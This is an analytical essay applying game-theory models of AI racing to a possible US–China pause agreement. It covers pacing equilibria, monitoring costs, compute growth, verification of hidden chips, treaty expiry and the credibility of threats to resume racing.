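Two players each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A player's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable player is at or below the threshold. Once that player is above it, both players face the same risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits, and this risk never falls as the distance above the threshold grows.

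Until a disaster happens, player i earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both profit if they advance together. Pacing means moving at speed g, exactly as fast as safety allows, so restraint in this model is a slower advance and not a standstill.

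Suppose the players are level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). If both race, profits grow at α − β, but the players run ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the resulting risk by an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising, risk. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth and takes away the effective hazard, so pacing is at least as good when

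effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose one player is slightly ahead and its rival always races. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, since the rival's progress hurts it equally either way, but it escapes the risk until the rival catches up. Slowing is worthwhile when the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, so above this level always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

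With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The table gives the outcomes when players base their choices only on current capabilities and the current state of safety.

| Effective hazard | Always racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | An equilibrium | Cannot last |
| From 0.5 to 1.0 | An equilibrium | An equilibrium |
| Above 1.0 | Not an equilibrium | An equilibrium |

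If the unit of time is a year, a hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster within the year, and a hazard of 1.0 means 63%. These risks are so high because the example makes racing extremely profitable. In a year without disaster, two racing players would each multiply their profits by 2.7. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, profits would grow by 22% a year, and the cutoffs would fall to yearly risks of about 10% and 18%. A company that expects to keep growing as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 will accept a high risk of disaster before it wants to slow down.

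Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, to 0.2 and 0.4 if g is 0.8. Greater harm from the rival's progress lowers only the smaller cutoff. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.25, because each player gains less when both race. Racing still remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 1.0. Intense rivalry therefore makes an agreement more valuable but no more certain to form.

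Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with a hazard of 0.9. From a tie on the threshold, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and racing about 0.345. They then suppose that one player is slightly ahead and considers slowing down until its rival draws level. If the rival will pace from then on, both are safe permanently. If the rival will keep racing, the leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races.

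#### The grim trigger in this model

Fudenberg and Koh also let players respond to the whole history of the game, which allows explicit threats. They prove that players who start tied on the safety threshold can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each values pacing at least as much as mutual racing at every capability level they would reach on the way. When that condition holds, a grim trigger is enough, meaning that both players pace until either one departs from pacing, after which both race forever.

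The proof uses more general profit functions than the exponential one above, and the two players may have different ones, so each must pass the test separately. Both must pass it at every later level of capability as well as the current one. If one player would prefer racing at some later level, permanent pacing cannot begin, because the threat to resume racing would no longer deter that player at that level.

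The breakout payoff T has disappeared from the condition because the players see each other's speeds at once, so a cheat has no time to build a lead before its rival responds. In the repeated table, if rivals could respond to a breach immediately instead of after a year, δ would rise to 1 and the condition would become C ≥ R. With instant detection, states need only prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Fudenberg and Koh show in an extension that a delay before rivals can see hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

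Their result also assumes that the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α, which is 1.0 in the example. Up to that ceiling, a player does best to race if its rival races, so the threat is believable. Above it, a player might prefer not to carry out the threat.

Below the lower cutoff, no threat can sustain permanent pacing. A player that races from the start gets at least the value of mutual racing whatever its rival does, and that is more than pacing offers, so the threat to resume racing does not deter it.

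Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms, and suggest only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In their model, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. A government that also counted its citizens' lives would accept pacing at a lower hazard. But the grim-trigger result is harder to apply to the two countries because it assumes a race that starts from a tie, and they are not level.

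When one player is ahead in the pacing equilibrium in the table, the follower races until it catches up, and the leader eventually slows down or stops to let it. The leader thus gives up its lead in exchange for a stable agreement. If capability is already too far above the safety threshold, the leader prefers to keep its lead and accept the danger, so it races forever.

#### When stopping is irreversible

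Players in this model can always speed up again, which allows racing to persist even when both would prefer to pace. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a companion case in which a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both know the other is rational, neither continues past the point at which it would want to stop if its rival were not advancing. A firm can safely stop first because its rival will see this and stop too. Endless racing becomes self-enforcing again if news of a stop arrives slowly or if the firms distrust each other. If each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

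Scrapping chips would be harder to reverse than leaving them idle, and so a more convincing sign of good faith. It would also weaken the threat to resume racing, since a state that has dismantled its chips cannot quickly carry out that threat.

### If one breach wins for good

A threat to resume racing deters cheating only if the other state can still carry it out afterward. If a successful breakout gives one state permanent control over the other, the loser cannot punish it later. The cheat then collects T every year instead of once, which is worth T/(1 − δ). Since T is larger than C, cheating is worth more than restraint no matter how patient the state is.

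In Gan's agreement game, a late breakout is final and no punishment follows it, so only the chance that the rival finds out in time deters a breach. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, finds the same mechanism behind this problem in revolutions, civil wars and international conflict. When relative power can shift sharply and quickly, every equilibrium may be wasteful, even if both sides know everything relevant. The side that is about to become stronger can't commit to not using its strength, so the other side has little reason to trust a settlement that both would prefer.

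In practice a breach might or might not be decisive. Let q be the probability that it wins permanently before the other side can respond. Otherwise the two race from the second year on. The average value of a breach per year is then

(1 − δ)T + δ[qT + (1 − q)R]

and restraint is at least as good if

δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

A chance of final victory therefore has the same effect as impatience. With Gan's numbers, a state that cared about the future as much as the present would comply as long as q was no more than 68%. For a state with a δ of 0.76, the limit would be 58%, or 29% if control of the technology were worth 10 instead of 4.

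The objection is fatal only if a breach is likely to be decisive, which depends on how an advantage in AI would work. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, advantage is gradual. With β = 1, a player that gets half a unit ahead reduces its rival's profit to 61% of what it would be if they were level. The lead can last as long as both race, but it never lets the leader stop the rival from earning something or racing in return, so a reversion threat works in this model.

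In Gan's calibration, whether a secret breach succeeds depends on what counts as winning. Suppose a follower six months behind starts racing secretly at the beginning of a 36-month pause, and the leader does nothing about it. The follower catches up after 12 months and moves ahead, but then it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The breach therefore fails if the first state to reach that level wins, but it may succeed if a temporary lead can do lasting damage, for instance through a military attack.

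When two states are equally capable, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead, so an agreement's prospects depend on how large a lead the cheat needs. At Gan's baseline cost of monitoring, no agreement can hold if six months of secret full-speed development is decisive, but one can at least start if the cheat would need nine months or more.

A lead may also be hard to keep. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that espionage, independent discovery and the spread of the technology may make even a decisive lead temporary. The American lead in public models has not let the United States stop Chinese development. That is weak evidence about superintelligence, which nobody has built and which might turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one.

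If the contest does have one final winner, restraint has to rest on fear of the technology instead of fear of the rival's response. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) analyses such a contest between a frontrunner and a laggard. If the laggard holds back, the frontrunner will too when

D ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × L − 1.

D is the harm from a disaster, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1, and W is how much worse it is to lose than to win. If a state races and wins, its AI is safe with probability s. L is the frontrunner's chance of losing when both states hold back. Racing while the other state holds back multiplies the frontrunner's odds of winning by eᴮ.

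Suppose W = 1, s = 0.9 and L = 0.4, and racing doubles the odds. The frontrunner then holds back if a disaster would be at least as bad as victory would be good (D ≥ 1). The laggard, whose chance of losing is 0.6, holds back if D ≥ 2. It needs to fear disaster more because it has more to gain by speeding up.

If states expected a breach to be decisive, they would have to prevent it, since punishment would come too late. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose AI chips with a built-in processor that could check what the chips are doing and, in some versions, enforce agreed rules on them. Their scheme still relies partly on retaliation, since Aarne and Petrie assume states can deter attempts to get round the hardware as long as those attempts can be detected.

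### What people do in repeated dilemmas

The formula shows when restraint can last, but not whether people will choose it. Experimenters study this by having volunteers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, a computer randomly determines whether the same pair will play another, and the probability that they do serves as δ.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students at New York University play such games. A player who defected on a cooperating partner earned 50 points, and the partner earned 12. Each player earned 25 points if both defected and 32, 40 or 48, depending on the session, if both cooperated. Each student played between 23 and 77 repeated games, usually with a new partner each time. The table shows how often they cooperated in the first round of a game and the smallest δ at which a grim trigger could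 sustain cooperation.

| Reward for mutual cooperation | Smallest δ needed | Cooperation at δ = 0.5 | Cooperation at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 points | 0.72 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 points | 0.40 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 points | 0.08 | 39% | 85% |

In the one case where δ was too low to sustain cooperation, with a reward of 32 points and a δ of 0.5, cooperation fell from 29% in the early games to about 6% once the students had experience. With a reward of 40 points and the same δ, players could have sustained cooperation, but more than four-fifths of first moves were still defections.

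The pattern holds across many experiments. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. From these data, it estimated how often people would cooperate in a game where the extra gain from cheating and the extra loss from being cheated are each half the gain from mutual cooperation. Gan's payoffs are a little more favourable to cooperation, with ratios of 0.47 and 0.27.

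| Estimated cooperation in the first round | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh repeated game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth repeated game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners respond only slightly to the expected number of future rounds, and players need several complete games to learn what those rounds are worth. The first row of the table is the most relevant because the United States and China would be playing for the first, and perhaps only, time. Governments can study the problem in advance, but even with δ close to 0.9, more than a third of beginners would start by defecting.

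One reason is that players aren't sure what their partner will do. The basic condition assumes that the rival will start by cooperating, so it leaves out the payoff from restraining while the rival races (0.6 in Gan's table). Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey also considers a player who thinks its partner is equally likely to follow a grim trigger or to always defect. With Gan's payoffs, such a player should cooperate only if δ is at least 0.42, compared with 0.32 under the basic condition.

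When δ is just above the basic threshold, a state needs considerable trust in its rival. At a δ of 0.35, it should restrain only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will too. The required confidence falls to 33% at a δ of 0.5 and to 10% at 0.75. Negotiators should therefore aim well above the minimum, for instance by reducing what an honest state loses in the first round if the other cheats.

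Experienced players rarely seem to use a grim trigger. In the 2011 experiment, two strategies, always defecting and tit for tat, accounted for 80% of choices in the later games. A tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. Most cooperation in the laboratory therefore rests on a threat that is milder than the one in the theorems and lets a pair recover after a breach.

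Talking beforehand can greatly increase cooperation. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites one experiment in which chat before play raised cooperation by 48 to 57 percentage points. In another, with four players, chat raised initial cooperation from almost zero to almost universal. In a third, structured promises between strangers did not increase cooperation. Governments negotiating a treaty would have much more time to talk than student subjects do, but also more reason to mislead each other.

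No player can win outright in any of these games. A newer experiment, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), comes closer to an AI race. Two players act as companies and choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The one that has made more progress by the end wins a prize of 100. Unsafe choices speed a player up but raise the chance that it will suffer a setback if it wins. The loser keeps its earnings from the rounds and faces no setback.

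*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares this game with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who always choose safety expect 59 points each. Two who never do expect 68 points each before accounting for the risk of a setback, so mutual safety is better when that risk is above 13%. In the experiment, falling behind drove players towards unsafe choices. A player who is behind will lose the prize anyway unless it catches up, so warning it that its rival will speed up too does little to deter it.

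## Detection, response time and the growth of compute

The threat to resume racing deters a breach only if the other side would find out in time to respond. It would not deter a state that could gain a decisive lead within one year and hide its training programme for two. The response window is the time the other side has to discover a breach and respond before it succeeds. Its length depends on how fast a cheat can gain ground, which depends in turn on compute. Under an agreement that limits only training, compute could keep growing.

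### How much delay restraint can survive

In the basic version of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, each player sees the other's speed immediately. An extension adds a fixed lag, L, between finishing an AI model internally and releasing it. Only released models earn profits or create danger, and a player sees its rival's models only after they are released.

A player that has promised to pace can secretly develop at full speed, 1, instead of at the speed of safety, g, until its rival detects the cheating. If detection takes time L, the cheat is by then L(1 − g) ahead. The rival can start racing at that point, but both now move at the same speed, so the cheat keeps its lead for as long as the race lasts.

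Whether the lead makes cheating worthwhile depends on how dangerous racing is. The model has two hazard cutoffs. Below the lower one, pacing still cannot last. Between the two, it can last only if the lag is no longer than a maximum, L*. Above the upper one, it can last with any lag, because the danger alone stops players from running ahead of safety.

Take the profits from the earlier example and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever anyone is ahead of safety. Permanent pacing is worth 0.40. A cheat whose rival notices at once gets 0.345, the value of mutual racing, and a cheat whose rival never notices gets 0.417. In between, cheating is worth

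0.417 − 0.072 × exp(−2.4L)

which reaches 0.40 when L is 0.61. If the unit of time is a year, pacing can survive a lag of about seven months. At a hazard of 0.75 the maximum falls to about three months, and at 0.6 to one. The less the players fear the technology, the faster they have to catch each other.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside AI evaluator such as METR that has staff inside the company. The equivalent between governments would be resident inspectors.

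### Paying for detection

The lag in that model is fixed and costs nothing, whereas in Gan's agreement game detecting a breach costs money and is not guaranteed. The game covers the decisions at a single review date and uses the same payoffs as before: C = 2.5 for mutual restraint, T = 3.2 for a successful breakout, R = 1.0 for mutual racing and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances.

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make if one state cheated. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each state pays 27m at the start and then secretly chooses whether to pause or advance. If only one advances and inspectors make a finding within the response window of w months, the other restarts its own programme, which is its better reply with these payoffs, and both get 1.0. If inspectors make no finding in time,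 the state that cheated gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

Findings arrive at random, so the chance that a cheat gets through the window unnoticed is exp(−mw). Cheating is therefore worth

exp(−mw) × T + [1 − exp(−mw)] × R

and a state does at least as well by complying if

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

In the deterrence bound, ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. With Gan's payoffs, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

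The participation bound sets a maximum on monitoring. A state joins only if restraint is worth at least as much to it as racing after it pays for monitoring, so the monitoring cost, 27m, can be no more than C − R, or 1.5. That limits m to at most 0.0556 findings a month. The two bounds meet at a window of 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter a breach costs more than the agreement is worth to the states paying for it.

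Inspectors can deter cheating with a low rate of detection. At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, they need at least 0.0319 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. At that rate, they have a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. This is just enough to deter a state that would lose 1.5 if caught in time and gain 0.7 otherwise.

However, a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To bring that down to 10%, the states would need 0.192 findings a month, at a cost of 5.2 each. The most that both would agree to pay would give them a 49% chance of catching a breach within 12 months. A government that wants protection against reckless or mistaken rivals as well as rational ones would find that hard to accept.

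### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. When the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy each month, so it takes 12 months to close the six-month gap.

During the pause both states keep adding chips but stop improving their models, so the visible gap between those models stays the same. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A secret project that starts later in the pause therefore starts with more compute and takes less time to match the leader's paused model.

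| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both states would rather race than pay for the monitoring that restraint requires. A review could support cooperation only until month 18.9, when catch-up time falls to the critical value of 6.89 months. Gan's proposed pause lasts 36 months.

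An inspection standard can also become too slow without anyone noticing. A system that finds breaches within ten months is fast enough in the first month of an agreement. A year later, a cheat needs only 8.6 months to catch up, so the same system would find the breach after the cheat had caught up.

### What moves the date

| Change to Gan's example | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
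|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower copies less and researches more (41% of progress from copying) | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |

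Cheaper monitoring helps most. At half the baseline cost, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, and after that the scheduled restart in month 36 would come before a government that cheated could catch up. Delay in restarting directly shortens the window. At the baseline cost, a government that needed more than about five months to restart could not support the agreement even on its first day.

If a follower six months behind the leader has as much compute, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At half the baseline cost, the critical window falls to 3.45 months, so an agreement between the two could at least begin.

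These cases matter because Gan's baseline follower is much weaker than China. Its own research runs at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, whereas China has about a seventh of America's compute. If Chinese laboratories used their compute as productively as American ones, Gan's assumptions would put their research at 38% of the American pace. In the cases Gan reports on either side of that figure, cooperation lasts until month 8.0 with a follower at 27% of the leader's pace and until month 2.5 with one at 42%. On this reading, a pause between America and China would need cheaper monitoring almost from the beginning.

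The agreement can also become more valuable if both states commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it along with the pause. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the payoff table raises C to 2.6. This makes a breakout less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months. The follower can catch up as fast as before, but the agreement can withstand this for longer. The benefit remains as long as verifying the safety research adds no more than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

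These dates are not forecasts. The payoffs and the monitoring cost are illustrative, and Gan does not derive the monitoring cost from any real inspection system. The game fixes the leader's window at 12 months, and if that window also shrank as compute grew, the baseline date could fall to month 12.4. Unequal stakes also change the baseline date, but the assumed risk of catastrophe matters even more. In a milder scenario where a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, states gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. The game also leaves out false alarms, and its monitoring cost does not include the military secrets that inspectors might learn.

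The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. The time available to respond during a pause shrinks whenever a potential cheat's resources grow while its target stays fixed. A ceiling on training runs allows that growth, whereas a freeze on installed compute would stop it and, in Gan's model, keep catch-up time at 12 months. Plan A's halt is supposed to last five years while states continue building data centres, so monitoring would have to become cheaper, or restarts faster, over that period.

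### What inspectors could find today

Experts disagree about whether verification tools are ready, largely because they assume different levels of access. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They assumed verification has to protect military and commercial secrets. Their scheme needs purpose-built devices in data centres and a jointly checked facility that can examine confidential records without revealing them.

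AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary, proposes monitoring a slowdown without new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of computing jobs. Many companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the monitoring system exists. Critics could object that the inspectors would see everything. The commentary argues that rival states can steal most of it anyway, but this probably understates the added exposure, because theft is slower and yields less than resident inspection.

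Both approaches work only at sites that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into tracking new chips, supervising known sites and finding hidden ones, and expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Cooling equipment can reveal a data centre. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs rows of cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips the equipment resembles what sits on the roof of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 chips fits inside a shipping container.

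How much this matters depends on the limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each threshold, assuming its chips run at half their rated speed.

| Chips at the hidden site (H100s) | Can satellites pick it out? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
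|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 8 months | Centuries |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 3 weeks | 63 years |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless disguised | 2 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | Yes, and hard to disguise | 6 hours | 8 months |

A low limit is therefore much harder to police than a high one. A state could break the lower limit within weeks at a site too small to notice, but it would need an enormous secret facility to break the higher one. Better algorithms make policing harder still, because the limit then has to come down over time.

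Sales records can help investigators find most AI chips, but not all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Even if a joint search found 98.5% of existing chips, as the Plan A forecasters expect, about 300,000 would still be missing, enough for several very large clusters.

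New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, one makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a supervised data centre, a hidden project would have only the chips its government had concealed before the agreement began. Its compute would not grow, and the response window would shrink far more slowly than in Gan's example. To get more compute, a cheating state would have to misuse chips at declared sites.

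Inspectors could begin counting those chips and installing cameras immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Checking a chip's location remotely would require new chips or an extra processor. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing such checks first on exported chips, which the United States already has a reason to track.

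It is harder to tell what a chip is doing. Electricity use can reveal a large computation, but power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. Software that classifies workloads works well when the operator cooperates, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to fool it. Newer work addresses that gap at a small scale. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, and the research behind it includes recordings of training hidden within ordinary service to customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but so far the device is only a schematic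 design.

Limits on research are the hardest to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers made about half the innovations behind two leading models using less compute than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail at scale, so a secret programme would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

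Scher relies mostly on people to detect small projects. His catalogue of 28 methods includes rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and short-notice inspections like those that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows but no state has ever requested. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. That estimate seems more plausible for private researchers than for a government programme, whose staff would be breaking the treaty on orders. Because an AI system has no colleagues to confide in or family to protect, automating the research may also weaken these methods.

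### From a finding to a response

A government can know about a breach for a long time before it acts. In 2024 the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. The department's rule against renting restricted chips through overseas data centres came only in November 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent complained that the department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

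The case concerns export controls, and evidence that a rival was secretly building superintelligence would presumably get faster attention. But the same motive for delay would exist under a treaty. Leaders who had staked their reputations on an agreement would want to be very sure of a breach before ending it, and the rival would have a plausible explanation ready. In Gan's example, a two-month delay shortens the agreement by eight months.

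Governments could save time by deciding in advance whom to call, what counts as serious evidence and how long the accused state has to open a suspected site. The United States and China have hardly begun to do this. In September Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that the mechanism was not yet operating and that contacts still went mainly through senior officials. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that the two countries also use their AI dialogue to prepare verification measures.

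### End dates, renewal and withdrawal

Even perfect detection cannot protect an agreement with a known end date. As in the repeated game, states are certain to race in the final year, so they have no reason to hold back the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Game theorists call this backward induction.

The chance of renewal interrupts it. Suppose the agreement runs for one year at a time, and the states renew with probability p unless somebody has cheated. Restraint is then worthwhile if

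δp ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

For a government that discounts the future by 5% a year, p has to be at least a third. Longer terms require a lower chance of renewal, because each renewal brings several more years of restraint. With five-year terms, a 10% chance is enough to deter such a government from breaching the agreement in the final year. These figures assume that inspectors find any breach by the end of the year and that the breach is not decisive. They also assume that no renewal is known to be the last.

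An end date can limit what a follower gains by cheating, an effect the repeated game leaves out. In Gan's model, a follower cannot overtake a paused leader if the scheduled restart comes first, so cheating near the end of the pause can gain a head start but not the lead. Short terms with a good prospect of renewal could combine this protection with that of repeated play, though between equally capable states a head start may be all a cheat needs.

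Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares a fixed time limit with other ways of ending an agreement. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents. But developers who expected no renewal would spend the last months preparing to race, and companies would know when to lobby.

The alternative is conditional expiry, under which the states raise the ceiling once they have met an agreed standard of safety. This removes the known final year, but developers would try to meet the letter of the standard with as little effort as possible, and a state that benefited from the pause could try to stop anyone from meeting it. If the test were a period without serious AI accidents, for example, such a state could deliberately cause an accident.

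Finke recommends a compromise in which the agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This postpones a question that nobody can answer yet, but it lets a state that wants to race leave the agreement easily by rejecting every proposal. An extension would also recreate a final date in year seven, unless the parties could extend again.

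Most comparable treaties also let a state leave early. START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic weapons, let a country withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Finke suggests four months' notice for an AI agreement, roughly the time the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. The withdrawal clause is mainly meant to let members react if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

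A right to withdraw can make secret cheating less attractive. If a state comes to believe that racing is better than restraint, it can announce this instead of breaking the agreement in secret. Withdrawing openly warns its rival, so the state can expect a payoff of 1.0 from mutual racing rather than 3.2 from a breakout, and it has no reason to leave merely to gain a lead. Restraint would probably not last long during the notice period, since the period is itself a short agreement with a known end.

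A state that has caught its rival cheating should not have to wait out the notice period. If it did, the wait would delay its restart by four months, and in Gan's example cooperation could be sustained only for about the first four months of the pause.

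## When the threat to resume racing is believable

A state that resumes racing to punish a breach also harms itself, because it must start paying for development again and it adds to a danger that both states share. A rival that doubts the state would accept this harm can cheat and expect it to keep holding back. Even a state that is willing to race may soon want to call off the punishment, or may not be sure that a breach took place.

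### What a restart costs

Gan works out the choice a government faces just after inspectors have reported a breach. It has already paid for the monitoring, so that money no longer matters. If it restarts its programme, it gets a contested race. If it keeps waiting, the cheat takes control of the technology. Restarting is better when

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

Here p₁ is the chance of catastrophe when one state advances, and p₂ is the chance when both do. Z is the value of controlling the technology, χ is the share of control the state expects from a race, and Y is the value of survival apart from control. Developing costs c and pausing costs d. The left-hand side is the control the state recovers by racing, multiplied by the chance of surviving to use it. The right-hand side is the extra cost of development plus the extra risk to everything else the state values.

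In the baseline example, the left-hand side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4, or 1.2. The right-hand side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.8. The government therefore restarts and gains 0.4.

That margin is small, and it disappears first for the weaker state. Suppose China expected to win only a quarter of the control in a race, because it has far less compute. The left-hand side would fall to 0.6, and China would do better to keep waiting. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, any state that expects less than a third of the control cannot credibly threaten to race. The stronger state could then cheat without fearing that the weaker one would resume racing, even though the agreement binds both equally.

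Fear of AI also weakens the threat. If survival is worth 3 to a government instead of 1, the two sides of the condition are equal. Above 3, the government would rather lose control of the technology than race for it. A president who has told the public that a race would probably kill everyone will have trouble convincing a rival that he would start one. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" makes an American threat to race easier to believe, although it also suggests he sees less reason to sign an agreement.

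### When racing is too dangerous to threaten

The baseline example assumes a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. In the AI scenario behind Gan's wider model, a race that begins at the start of the pause carries an 80% risk. At 80%, the left-hand side of the condition falls to 0.4, while the extra cost of development alone is 0.6, so the leader would rather wait than resume racing in response to a breach. No amount of monitoring can deter a follower that knows the leader would not respond to a breach it detected.

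Safety research during the pause gradually makes the threat to resume racing believable again. In Gan's model, a year of this research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. After 6.1 months, a race is survivable enough for the leader to respond to a breach by resuming it. But compute keeps growing, and at the baseline cost of monitoring, the response window becomes too short after month 10.4. The threat can therefore sustain the agreement only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, and the two states would need some other reason to keep it for the first six months.

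In Gan's milder scenario, with a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the first day, but the agreement is worth too little to last. Even halving the cost of monitoring extends it only to month 5.3. In Gan's examples, the threat to race works best when governments are frightened enough to want an agreement but still willing to race if it fails.

Fudenberg and Koh come to nearly the opposite conclusion about extreme danger. In their model, danger alone can hold players to pacing, and a high enough hazard rules out permanent racing even if players can respond to everything that has happened. A player can always pause, which leaves its rival alone at the frontier with its own reasons not to run far ahead of safety. Pausing therefore guarantees the player a minimum payoff, and any equilibrium must give it at least that much. Fudenberg and Koh use this minimum to strengthen the same argument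 at earlier moments, and so limit the chance of disaster by any given date.

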